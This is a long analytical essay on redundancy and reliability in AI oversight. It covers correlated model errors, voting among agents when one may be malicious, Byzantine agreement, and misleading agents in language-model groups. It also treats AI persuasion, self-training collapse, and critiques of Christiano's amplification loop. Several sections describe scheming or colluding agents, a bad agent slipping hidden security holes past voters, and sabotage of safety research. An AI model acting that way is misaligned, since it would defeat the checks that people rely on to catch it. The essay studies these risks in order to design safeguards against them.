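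Where models do differ, the differences are useful. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker models already trained for the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. The gains were larger when teacher and student made less similar errors. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between them weakened the correlation between error similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The experiment does not show that making two models less similar would increase the gain, because nobody has a good way to change a model's similarity without also changing its ability.

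Changing the method of checking is probably more promising than changing the model. Nuclear engineers use protection systems that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, so that a mistake about one need not affect the other. For an AI agent, running a program's tests or looking up a cited source can expose an error that every model misses. But whoever writes the tests may misunderstand the task in the same way as the agent.

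Different versions can also detect errors without correcting them. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's wing-flap controls, where two programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The crew could still land safely with backup procedures. A railway in Sweden turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. This kind of check needs only two versions and a safe way to stop, but it misses cases where both make the same mistake. At the average rate on Helm, two models that both answered wrongly would raise no alarm 60% of the time.

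Littlewood and Rushby defend diversity despite the shared failures. Airbus flight-control systems with diverse software had accumulated a great many hours of service with apparently no critical failure, and Knight and Leveson's experiments showed that the benefit could be considerable on average. But engineers have no way to tell how much a particular pair of versions, or a new group of language models, gains from diversity. The question has become practical again because code is now easy to generate, and *Reliability via N-version programming* reports that people have started to experiment with having language models write many versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, they may be no more diverse than repeated samples of its answers.

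### Safety methods with common weaknesses

A developer might use several AI safety methods at once, in the hope that one will work if the others fail. This kind of redundancy depends on the same condition. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail once in 10 billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail 10% of the time, so using all ten is no more reliable than using one.

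Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. These included sudden jumps in ability, early deception by the AI, collusion between AIs, and dangerous generalisation from training to new situations. Three widely compatible methods had nearly the same weaknesses. Training a model on human ratings was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training it on another AI's ratings, or training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, was vulnerable to the same five and to collusion.

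The best-matched practical pair was debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. Debate can expose an AI that only pretends to share its users' goals, while representation engineering does not depend on AIs refusing to collude. In Dung and Mai's table, both clearly fail only under dangerous generalisation. Nobody has yet shown that the two work together in a leading model.

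The analysis also covers iterated amplification, the family of methods that includes Christiano's training loop. The table marks it as vulnerable only to high cost and dangerous generalisation, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to deception and collusion, so the table probably understates the method's vulnerabilities. They call the analysis exploratory. It rests on judgement, not measured failure rates, and two methods that share a weakness will not necessarily fail together.

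AI systems may soon do much of the research on which such judgements depend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this research could contain shared errors even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers judge whether the next is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. In their example, agents produce ten papers that each give some evidence against scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

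The effect of that common assumption can be large. Suppose the odds start even, and an experiment gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the next agent is not scheming and 40% of the time if it is. Ten independent reassuring results would raise the odds against scheming to 1,024 to 1. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind the experiments is wrong, and that if it is, they give reassuring results 80% of the time whether or not the agent is scheming. The same ten results then raise the odds to only about 10 to 1. Further results based on the theory can hardly improve those odds, just as adding copies cannot remove a failure they all share.

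Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated errors. Research agents may have the same weights and training, human reviewers share biases, and papers rely on the same methods and concepts. Training agents on human approval can also make errors harder to find, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Ordinary research corrects many errors when later experiments fail, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

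Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research would be more correlated than human research, but they don't measure this directly. The studies of matching errors make the claim plausible, but they used multiple-choice questions, which are a poor model of research. Human scientists also share training and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues note that a whole field can accept a mistaken idea for decades, as physicists did with the luminiferous ether, a medium they thought carried light.

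Comparing papers in pairs would not always reveal that their errors are dependent. Suppose that one method fails when a first coin lands heads, another when a second coin lands heads, and a third when the two coins match. Each fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent methods would. But all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on forecasts of correlated events with known outcomes, which would measure how well they combine evidence that is not independent.

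## When the faulty copy is abler than the others

Mixing different models makes shared failures less likely, but the models also tend to differ in ability. Christiano thought his scheme would work only if the agents had roughly equal abilities, and that any other scheme would probably need this too. In his extreme example, an agent is usually a friendly human but has a small chance of being a malicious superintelligence. Some groups of three will then contain two humans and a superintelligence. The humans could outvote it, but it would probably influence the discussion far more than they would.

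Copies of a single model start with the same abilities, so they come closest to meeting this condition. But Christiano's definition limits only how often bad agents occur, not how capable they are.

### How an agent can do harm without winning

If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, a group of three includes at least one bad agent about 3% of the time. Voting is therefore more reliable than using a single agent only if the good agents can usually stop a bad one from controlling the outcome.

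Suppose the good agents always recognise and reject the bad agent's proposals. They still have to choose between their own two proposals. If both look acceptable, each good agent approves both, and the bad agent's approval decides which one wins. If the bad agent sees a flaw in one that the others have missed, it will approve the flawed proposal.

For example, suppose the same three agents make all the design decisions for a computer program. Each good agent's proposal has a 0.4% chance of containing a security hole that only a bad agent can see. A hole does no harm unless a bad agent in the group exploits it later. An agent is bad 1% of the time, so a single agent working alone causes a disaster 1% of the time. The results for groups of three follow.

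| Design decisions | Chance that a lone bad agent gets a hole into the program | Chance of disaster with three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 33% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 80% | 2.4% |

The last column includes the 0.03% of groups in which bad agents are the majority. With 50 decisions, the bad agent's influence cancels the whole gain from voting, even though none of its proposals wins. With more decisions, the group is less reliable than a single agent.

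The effect matters less for flaws that do harm by themselves, because good agents working alone would suffer from them too. For such flaws, voting stops reducing the total risk only when hidden flaws would ruin about a third of projects anyway. At that point, honest mistakes are a much bigger problem than bad agents.

Christiano replied that if the agents are equally able, the two good agents can see the same flaws as the bad one, so they both vote for the sound proposal and outvote it. A flaw then gets through only when both good agents' proposals contain one, which happens in about 0.08% of groups with one bad agent over 50 decisions. But if the bad agent can see flaws that the good agents can't, the flawed proposal looks as good to them as the sound one. They have no reason to vote against it, so they can't counteract the bad agent's choice.

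The relevant gap in ability is therefore the number of flaws that the bad agent notices and the good agents miss. If the good agents learned to spot nine in ten of these flaws, it would take about 500 decisions, rather than 50, to cancel the gain from voting.

A different voting rule could also reduce the bad agent's influence. If the group chose at random among all proposals with at least two approvals, both good proposals would qualify whatever the bad agent did. Over 50 decisions, the chance of disaster would fall from 1.0% to about 0.56%. The remaining risk would come from holes that still get in by chance, which the bad agent could exploit. The rule also wouldn't stop the bad agent from talking a good agent into a worse proposal before the vote.

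### What the theory of lying components guarantees

Computer scientists have studied malicious components since at least 1980, when *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport) showed that a system with three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one that can send different messages to the other two. Engineers had assumed that three processors were enough.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explained the result with a story in which a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

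Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that he heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander could be the traitor and have sent the two men different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who heard "retreat" has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, so no procedure works for three generals when one may be a traitor.

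Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, who each tell the other two what they heard. Each lieutenant then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision. In general, more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal. This is true even if they only need to agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of each other.

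Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier. A lieutenant can no longer misreport a loyal commander's order, because he would need the commander's signature on the false version. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants compare them, see that he is a traitor, and apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. Three generals are then enough to withstand one traitor. Pease and colleagues found that tolerating n faulty processors requires 3n+1 processors in general, but that 2n+1 are enough with digital signatures.

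A shared record that nobody can alter serves the same purpose as signatures, so Christiano's three agents can reach agreement even if one of them lies, though they may still agree on something bad.

Lamport and colleagues wanted their generals to avoid bad plans as well as to agree. They found the first condition hard to state precisely, because that would require defining a bad plan, so they did not try and relied on voting instead. If the choice is between attack and retreat, they argued, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then "neither decision could be called bad".

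That step fails in the example of the security hole. The good agents cannot see the hole, so they have no preference between the two proposals, even though one is bad. An even split shows only that the options look equally good to the voters. Some newer systems therefore add a separate judgement of quality. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) proposes a design in which some agents write answers and others score and rank them, though the scorers are still limited by what they can see.

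### Groups of language models with a misleading member

Language models often fail to agree even when they have no reason to prefer one answer to another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 such agents to settle on one of the whole numbers they had started with. Without any liars, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups using the larger of the two models, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded 67.4% of the time, and those using the smaller one 15.8%. Merely telling the larger model's agents that liars might be present reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added real liars, the groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

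Classical methods can repair much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using a small Llama model. With six liars, the honest agents failed to agree in all 30 runs, although theory guarantees that a working procedure exists for a group of this size. When the researchers removed the highest and lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest, the groups agreed nearly every time. This worked so well partly because the liars pushed towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could stay within the honest agents' range.

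Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured the effect on answer quality. In their system, three models draft a reply, three more revise it, and a seventh writes the final version. In one test, the questions were hard and concerned long passages that the final model could not read, so it depended on the other six. The figures below show its accuracy when one of those six argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

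| Size of the final model | No misleading agent | One misleading agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 91.8% |

The smallest model lost 26 points and the larger ones lost 7 to 10. A different final model's score fell much further, from 92.8% to 44.3%, when each of the other agents had only part of the passage. It then had fewer independent accounts to compare with the misleading one.

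The misleading agent's size also mattered, though less clearly. On a test of open questions, Wolf and colleagues compared the same agent in a truthful and a misleading role. Making the agent misleading lowered the group's score by 7.0 points when it was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 4.5 when it was Mixtral, a larger model, and 11.3 when it was the largest Llama. With the largest Llama misleading it, the group scored 37.9%, about the same as the final model working alone. Some of the loss comes from missing a strong model's honest help, so the comparison does not isolate the harm done by deception.

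Grouping the replies by similarity and discarding the smaller cluster restored the score to 50.2%, slightly above the group's original score. This defence relies on the misleading reply being unlike the others. It would not help against a bad agent that only chooses between two honest proposals, because neither proposal would stand out.

Some groups resist sabotage well. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, but the teams did only slightly worse. The agents tended to compromise between everyone's views, which diluted the saboteur's influence.

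The same habit made good advice less effective. When one member had the official answers and the others knew it was the expert, the teams' errors on three such tasks were still 59% to 82% larger than the expert's own. The more capable member of these teams therefore had too little influence, the opposite of what Christiano feared. But the saboteur was no more capable than its teammates, and its ranking was as wrong as possible. The teams could also average rankings, which is usually impossible with program designs.

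### Does the abler agent persuade the others?

Christiano's concern about discussion depends on how persuasive the bad agent is and how easily the good agents are persuaded. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) separated these factors by having seven language models try to persuade each other in pairs. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but the persuader's ability made much less difference. The second result came from simple questions, where a listener can often work out the answer for itself. An abler persuader may have a larger advantage on questions that the listener cannot check.

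Resistance to a group also varies greatly between models. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents running Google's gemini-2.5-flash corrected an initial wrong consensus 34.4% of the time, and those running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did so 30.0% of the time. Agents running a smaller Gemini model did so only 3.6% of the time.

More capable listeners can be more vulnerable to some styles of argument. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) placed an agent in a group with three hostile ones and varied their style of argument. Appeals to credibility or logic added little harm when the agent ran a 7-billion-parameter model, but they clearly reduced the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have followed the arguments well enough for them to mislead it.

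This can happen without malice. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often gave up right answers to agree with their peers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a similar problem among three models judging the outcomes of prediction-market questions. After discussion, GPT-4o had ten fewer correct answers overall and DeepSeek's model had six more. The models disagreed mainly on ambiguous questions, where a well-argued wrong answer is hard to tell from a right one.

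The best evidence on groups of humans and AI comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a later experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

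The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

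These results support Christiano's worry about the superintelligence and the two humans, but the conditions differed from his. Participants talked to one persuader at a time, with nobody to point out its errors, and policy questions often have no answer that both sides would accept as correct. Among people who rated the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading would not help a group that votes straight after a discussion.

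The result for the slowed-down AI suggests a simple precaution: give every agent the same small word limit. This would reduce any advantage an agent gains by writing more, but a bad agent could still use its words on an argument whose flaw the others cannot see.

### Time spent talking instead of thinking

Discussion also takes time from the work itself. In redundant computing, three copies use three times the resources, but each still does the whole computation. If Christiano's agents have a day to respond and spend eight hours criticising each other's proposals, each has only sixteen hours left for its own.

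Several experiments have compared discussion with letting each agent reconsider its answer alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 66.7% of a set of hard general-knowledge questions correctly after revising alone and 60.7% after debate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), reading each other's full reasoning raised the agents' individual accuracy from 42.2% to 45.9% on questions where they had disagreed. But over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time with either method, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

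Agents that become more accurate individually may add little to a vote if their remaining errors become more alike. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate among three agents with the same number of rounds of private reflection. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate, depending on the model.

When the limit is on total computation rather than time, running several copies leaves less thinking for each. Suppose a group has enough computation for either one long run or a vote among three runs, each a third as long. The better choice depends on how much the extra thinking helps. The table assumes that each question has one right answer and that the runs fail independently.

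| Effect of thinking three times as long | Three short runs are better if one long run fails less than |
|---|---|
| No effect | 50% of the time |
| Errors fall by a factor of 1.7 | 13% |
| Errors fall by a factor of 3 | 4% |
| Errors fall by a factor of 9 | 0.4% |

One long run is therefore better for hard problems where extra thought helps a lot, and several short runs are better once errors are rare. Shared errors are another reason to prefer one long run, if more thinking removes them. In the checkers puzzles, for instance, replies that began a few moves earlier corrected errors that voting alone could not. But a longer run can also reduce accuracy if the model keeps revising its own answers, as happened with gpt-oss-20b.

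All of this concerns honest mistakes. More thinking does not make a bad agent good, and it may help the agent find a flaw that the others will miss. Protecting against bad agents therefore still requires several agents, even when one long run would solve the problem better. Thinking before they talk may also make the good agents harder to mislead. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, models that reasoned first were more likely to keep a correct answer when another model argued against it.

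## Whether reliability survives repeated amplification and training

Christiano's training loop would alternate between voting, which makes the agents somewhat less capable, and capability amplification, which multiplies their errors. The loop helps only if a full cycle leaves the agents both more capable and more reliable.

### How much ability a vote can cost

Suppose a vote divides the failure probability by R and reduces capability by Δ, while a capability step multiplies the failure probability by R′ and increases capability by Δ′. After v votes and c capability steps, failures are rarer if v log R is greater than c log R′, and capability is higher if cΔ′ is greater than vΔ. Both are true if

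log R′ / log R < v/c < Δ′/Δ.

A suitable ratio of votes to capability steps exists whenever the quantity on the left is smaller than the one on the right. Rearranging gives Christiano's condition:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

If the logarithms are base 10, the left side is the capability gained per tenfold increase in error, and the right side is the capability lost per tenfold decrease.

For example, suppose a capability step makes 1,000 calls, any of which can spoil the answer, and adds 10 points on some scale of ability. Suppose also that a lone bad proposal wins one vote in ten, so each vote multiplies the failure probability by about 0.3. The table shows one capability step combined with different numbers of votes.

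| Votes | Failure probability multiplied by | Change in ability if a vote costs 1 point | Change in ability if a vote costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.1 | +6 | +2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | +5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.73 | +4 | −2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | +3 | −4 |

If each vote lowers ability by 1 point, six or seven votes per capability step improve both ability and reliability. If each vote lowers ability by 2 points, no number of votes improves both. The capability step gains 3.3 points of ability for each tenfold increase in error, while voting loses 1.9 points for each tenfold decrease in error in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

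Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that real methods could meet the condition. The condition treats the four quantities as constants, but R would probably fall as votes are repeated, because the bad proposals that survive one vote tend to be the persuasive ones. Computation is also a limit, since six nested votes use 729 copies for each of the 1,000 calls, or 729,000 runs for one answer, and training needs many answers.

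### Why squaring the error is so much better

If two good agents can always agree, a vote reduces the failure probability from ε to about 3ε². A capability step of 1,000 calls then raises it to about 3,000ε², which is lower than ε if ε is below 1 in 3,000. Repeating the cycle therefore lowers the failure probability if the agents start below that threshold and raises it if they start above.

| Cycles | Starting at 1 in 10,000 | Starting at 1 in 1,000 |
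|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.0003% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.000002% | 87% |

A vote that greatly reduces ability can still work if errors are rare enough. If a vote lowered ability by 25 points, making up the loss would take three capability steps, which would multiply errors by a billion and lower the threshold to 1 in 3 billion. Any fixed loss of ability has a threshold of this kind, which is why Christiano thought the loop was almost guaranteed to work for small enough ε. If a vote only divides errors by a constant, there is no such threshold, because each cycle multiplies ε by the same factor however small ε is.

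Christiano thought the constant factor was more likely, because good agents will sometimes fail to agree or to notice a bad proposal. Shared failures are worse, because the capability step multiplies them and the vote does not offset this.

He also pointed out that the human overseer and the learning procedure limit how reliable the agents can become. Suppose that they introduce new failures with probability λ in each cycle. The failure probability x then settles where

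x = 3,000x² + λ.

This equation has a solution only if λ is at most 1 in 12,000. If λ is 1 in 20,000, the failure rate settles at about 1 in 16,000. If λ is 1 in 10,000, the failure rate rises every cycle, slowly at first, until nearly every answer is bad. The newest agent can't be more reliable than the training that produced it, just as the output of von Neumann's circuits can't be more reliable than the last gate. A human who ruined one task in a thousand would be too unreliable for this version of the loop, unless several people also voted or the system could tolerate some bad calls.

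### Whether training already averages out errors

Christiano thought a separate reliability step was completely necessary if agents learn by imitation. An agent that copies an overseer who fails 1% of the time will also fail about 1% of the time, and the next capability step multiplies that rate.

He thought reinforcement learning might be different. In this method, an agent tries actions, receives scores for them, and learns to choose the actions that score highest on average. Averaging many scores has much the same effect as a vote among many overseers. If scores run from 0 to 1, an overseer that fails 1% of the time can change an action's average score by at most 0.01. Suppose a useful action deserves 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1. Even if the overseer gives the useful action 0 and the harmful one 1 whenever it fails, their averages are 0.891 and 0.109, so the agent still learns to choose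 the useful one.

The argument is strong for large differences in score but weak for small ones. Suppose the good action scores 0.9, and another action is just as useful except for a 1% chance of disaster, which would score 0. The risky action's fair average is then 0.891. An overseer that turns malicious 1% of the time can then give the risky action a 1 and the good action a 0, which raises the risky action's average to 0.892 and lowers the good one's to 0.891. The agent therefore learns to take a 1% risk of disaster every time, so it is no more reliable than one that had copied the overseer.

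Systematic errors cause more trouble. If the overseer always misjudges a kind of input that occurs one time in a hundred, the average error is still small, but the agent can learn to behave badly on those inputs. If it always gives full marks to one harmful action in a hundred, the agent may learn to choose that action every time. Averaging more scores can't help in either case, because every score contains the same mistake.

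Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on how far such mistakes spread in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models, with wrong answer keys for a chosen share of the questions. Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph puzzles did worse on new problems once at least half of the keys were wrong. Llama's reward on the training questions rose at a similar rate however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers. So models can learn a fixed error on particular questions without necessarily carrying it over to others. The wrong keys followed no consistent pattern, however, whereas an overseer with a consistent blind spot would teach a pattern that the agent could apply to new questions.

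Christiano added that reinforcement learning is never perfect at finding the best action. If the trained agent keeps a small chance of choosing badly, capability amplification multiplies that chance, so a separate reliability step may still be necessary.

### Möhn's test with a failing overseer

Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, set out to measure when overseer failures grow during training and when they shrink. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt the code from a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues to reinforcement learning and deliberately introduce overseer failures. The original code used supervised learning, in which the agent learned to reproduce answers from an overseer. That overseer was a model of a human's decisions working with copies of the agent.

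Möhn first introduced failures into the supervised version, using a tiny model and easy tasks. The task in the code is to work out where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. It divides into smaller questions. For example, two questions about four shuffles each can give the item's position after eight.

The trained agent became more reliable than its overseer, likely because a model that always gives its most probable answer doesn't reproduce the overseer's occasional errors. If the overseer gives the right answer 90% of the time and various wrong ones otherwise, the right answer is the most probable. Imitation can therefore reduce errors by itself, which weakens the claim that it always needs a separate reliability step.

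This explanation depends on each question having one right answer. In the earlier example with 1,000 good answers, the bad answer was more common than any single good one. An imitator that always gave the most probable answer would fail every time, while one that chose answers at the same rates as the overseer would fail 1% of the time.

Möhn warned that his small experiments yielded few insights. Apart from this result, they mostly confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He left alignment research in 2020. His public files include an analysis of how to build the reinforcement-learning version but no results from it, so his experiment doesn't test Christiano's argument about scores.

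### Models that learn from their own majority answers

More recent experiments have trained language models on their own votes. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times. Each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward, and the process repeats with the updated model. Voting serves as the stronger overseer, and the training is a form of distillation.

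In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the questions in four tests without using the answer keys. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% | 26.9% → 46.7% |
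| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 57.8% → 69.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

After training, a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate than a majority vote among 64 answers from the original model, so training had done more than teach the model to reproduce the original vote in one answer. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to continually updating the votes, which become more accurate as the model improves. Training on one test also raised scores on the others.

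Some of the gain may come from learning to finish answers within the token limit rather than from better reasoning. Before training, a smaller Qwen model was less accurate on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), so difficulty can't have been its main problem. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average reply from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072.

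The method worked even when the vote was wrong on most questions. On AIME 2024, the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions at the start, yet Zuo and colleagues calculated that 92% of the rewards were correct. The original model's answers were so scattered that the most common one accounted for only 16.6% of them. So when the vote picks a wrong answer, most answers are different from it, and the wrong ones among them correctly get a reward of 0. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because whenever the vote is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and any right answers get 0.

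### How agreement replaces accuracy

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of a model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. It concludes that this training makes a model worse on questions where its most common answer was wrong to begin with.

The vote formula for three copies illustrates the effect. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each round trains the model to be right as often as a majority vote among three copies of the previous model. The model starts out right 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

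| Round | Accuracy where the right answer leads | Accuracy where the wrong answer leads | Average accuracy | Chance that two copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% | 50% | 59% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 50% | 94% |

The model becomes much more consistent without becoming more accurate. Voting among its copies also stops helping, because the copies now make the same mistakes.

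Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Let α be the share of questions on which the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If its accuracy on every question differs from one half by at least γ, the share of wrong majority answers from m samples lies within e^(−2mγ²) of α. With γ at 0.2, that margin is 7.7 percentage points for 32 samples and 0.6 for 64. More samples bring the error rate closer to α but do not reduce α. Without outside information, nobody can generally tell which confident majorities are wrong.

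If training changed the answers to each question separately, accuracy could never exceed the share of questions on which the right answer was the most common one at the start. The improvements beyond the original vote therefore require learning on one question to help with others, but the same kind of transfer can also ruin a model.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority rewards for longer and on larger sets of problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the right answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 hard problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same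 final answer to almost every problem, which earned the highest possible reward because its answers all matched.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer to match the consensus.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to training on one problem changing the model's answers to others. In its experiments, removing a pattern of change common to all the problems prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse again. Collapse was worse when the training set was larger and when the original model's answers were more varied. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' result with only 30 problems, where the model settled on one answer to each and its accuracy stayed high. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also found that small training sets prevent collapse, and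 that training can improve reasoning even when the majority votes are wrong.

Collapse is common enough to matter but is not inevitable. Wang and colleagues tested Zuo and colleagues' method on five small models and six tests, and scored each run by its final result, even if an earlier one was better. The method raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. One of the drops was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test of mathematical knowledge. Wang and colleagues' own method, which makes smaller changes when a vote is close, collapsed twice.

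The remedies that work best use a reference point that training can't change. Shafayat and colleagues kept the model near its peak by testing it on a few problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy fell. Taking all majority answers from the original model, rather than the one being trained, also kept training stable and produced similar gains. Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems prevented collapse for at least three passes through them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an outside tool, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain a larger share of the vote in every round.

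### Errors that pass to every later agent

These experiments ran without human involvement, whereas Christiano's overseer takes part in every round. Critics have argued that undetected errors would spread even with an overseer. Their argument assumes that voting removes every error a good agent can recognise. A small error that no agent recognises would survive the vote, enter thousands of copies in the next round, and appear in many forms in the answers that train the next agent.

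One reason to expect such errors, according to the critics, is that an agent learns from what the human does but can't see the memories behind each decision. It might therefore learn to behave as though it accepted correction without learning why, and act differently in unfamiliar situations. Each round of voting would keep the agents close to the previous generation, which may already have drifted away from the human. After 100 rounds that each moved the agents one unit, they would typically be about 10 units from their starting point if the directions were random, but 100 units away if every round moved them the same way.

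Christiano replies to the point about memories that all machine learning has this problem, so it isn't a reason for this loop in particular to fail. That is a fair answer to the claim that the loop is uniquely flawed, but it doesn't show that the errors would be harmless. The critics also seem to overstate how fast the agents drift when they count each of the thousands of copies as a separate step. If the copies all contain the same error, the error has more chances to do damage, but the agents don't move any further from the human.

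How much the human can correct depends on whether they understand the agents' work. Christiano hoped to solve this problem with informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer examines a weaker agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The critics answer that the human is no more capable than the agents they direct, so having the human check everything would limit the whole system's capability.

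### Whether the parts can work together

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) objected more broadly that he could see possible answers to individual problems, but no single version of the proposal in which all the answers held at once.

Yudkowsky's main example was imitation. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but he argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program needs more skill to play Go exactly like a particular master than to beat him. An AI able to imitate people that well would already be powerful enough to be dangerous, so the designers would have to make it safe before the method could begin. A rougher imitation would be easier to build, but might behave harmfully in ways people can't detect. For instance, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube correctly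 while also using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals, which testing its solutions would not reveal.

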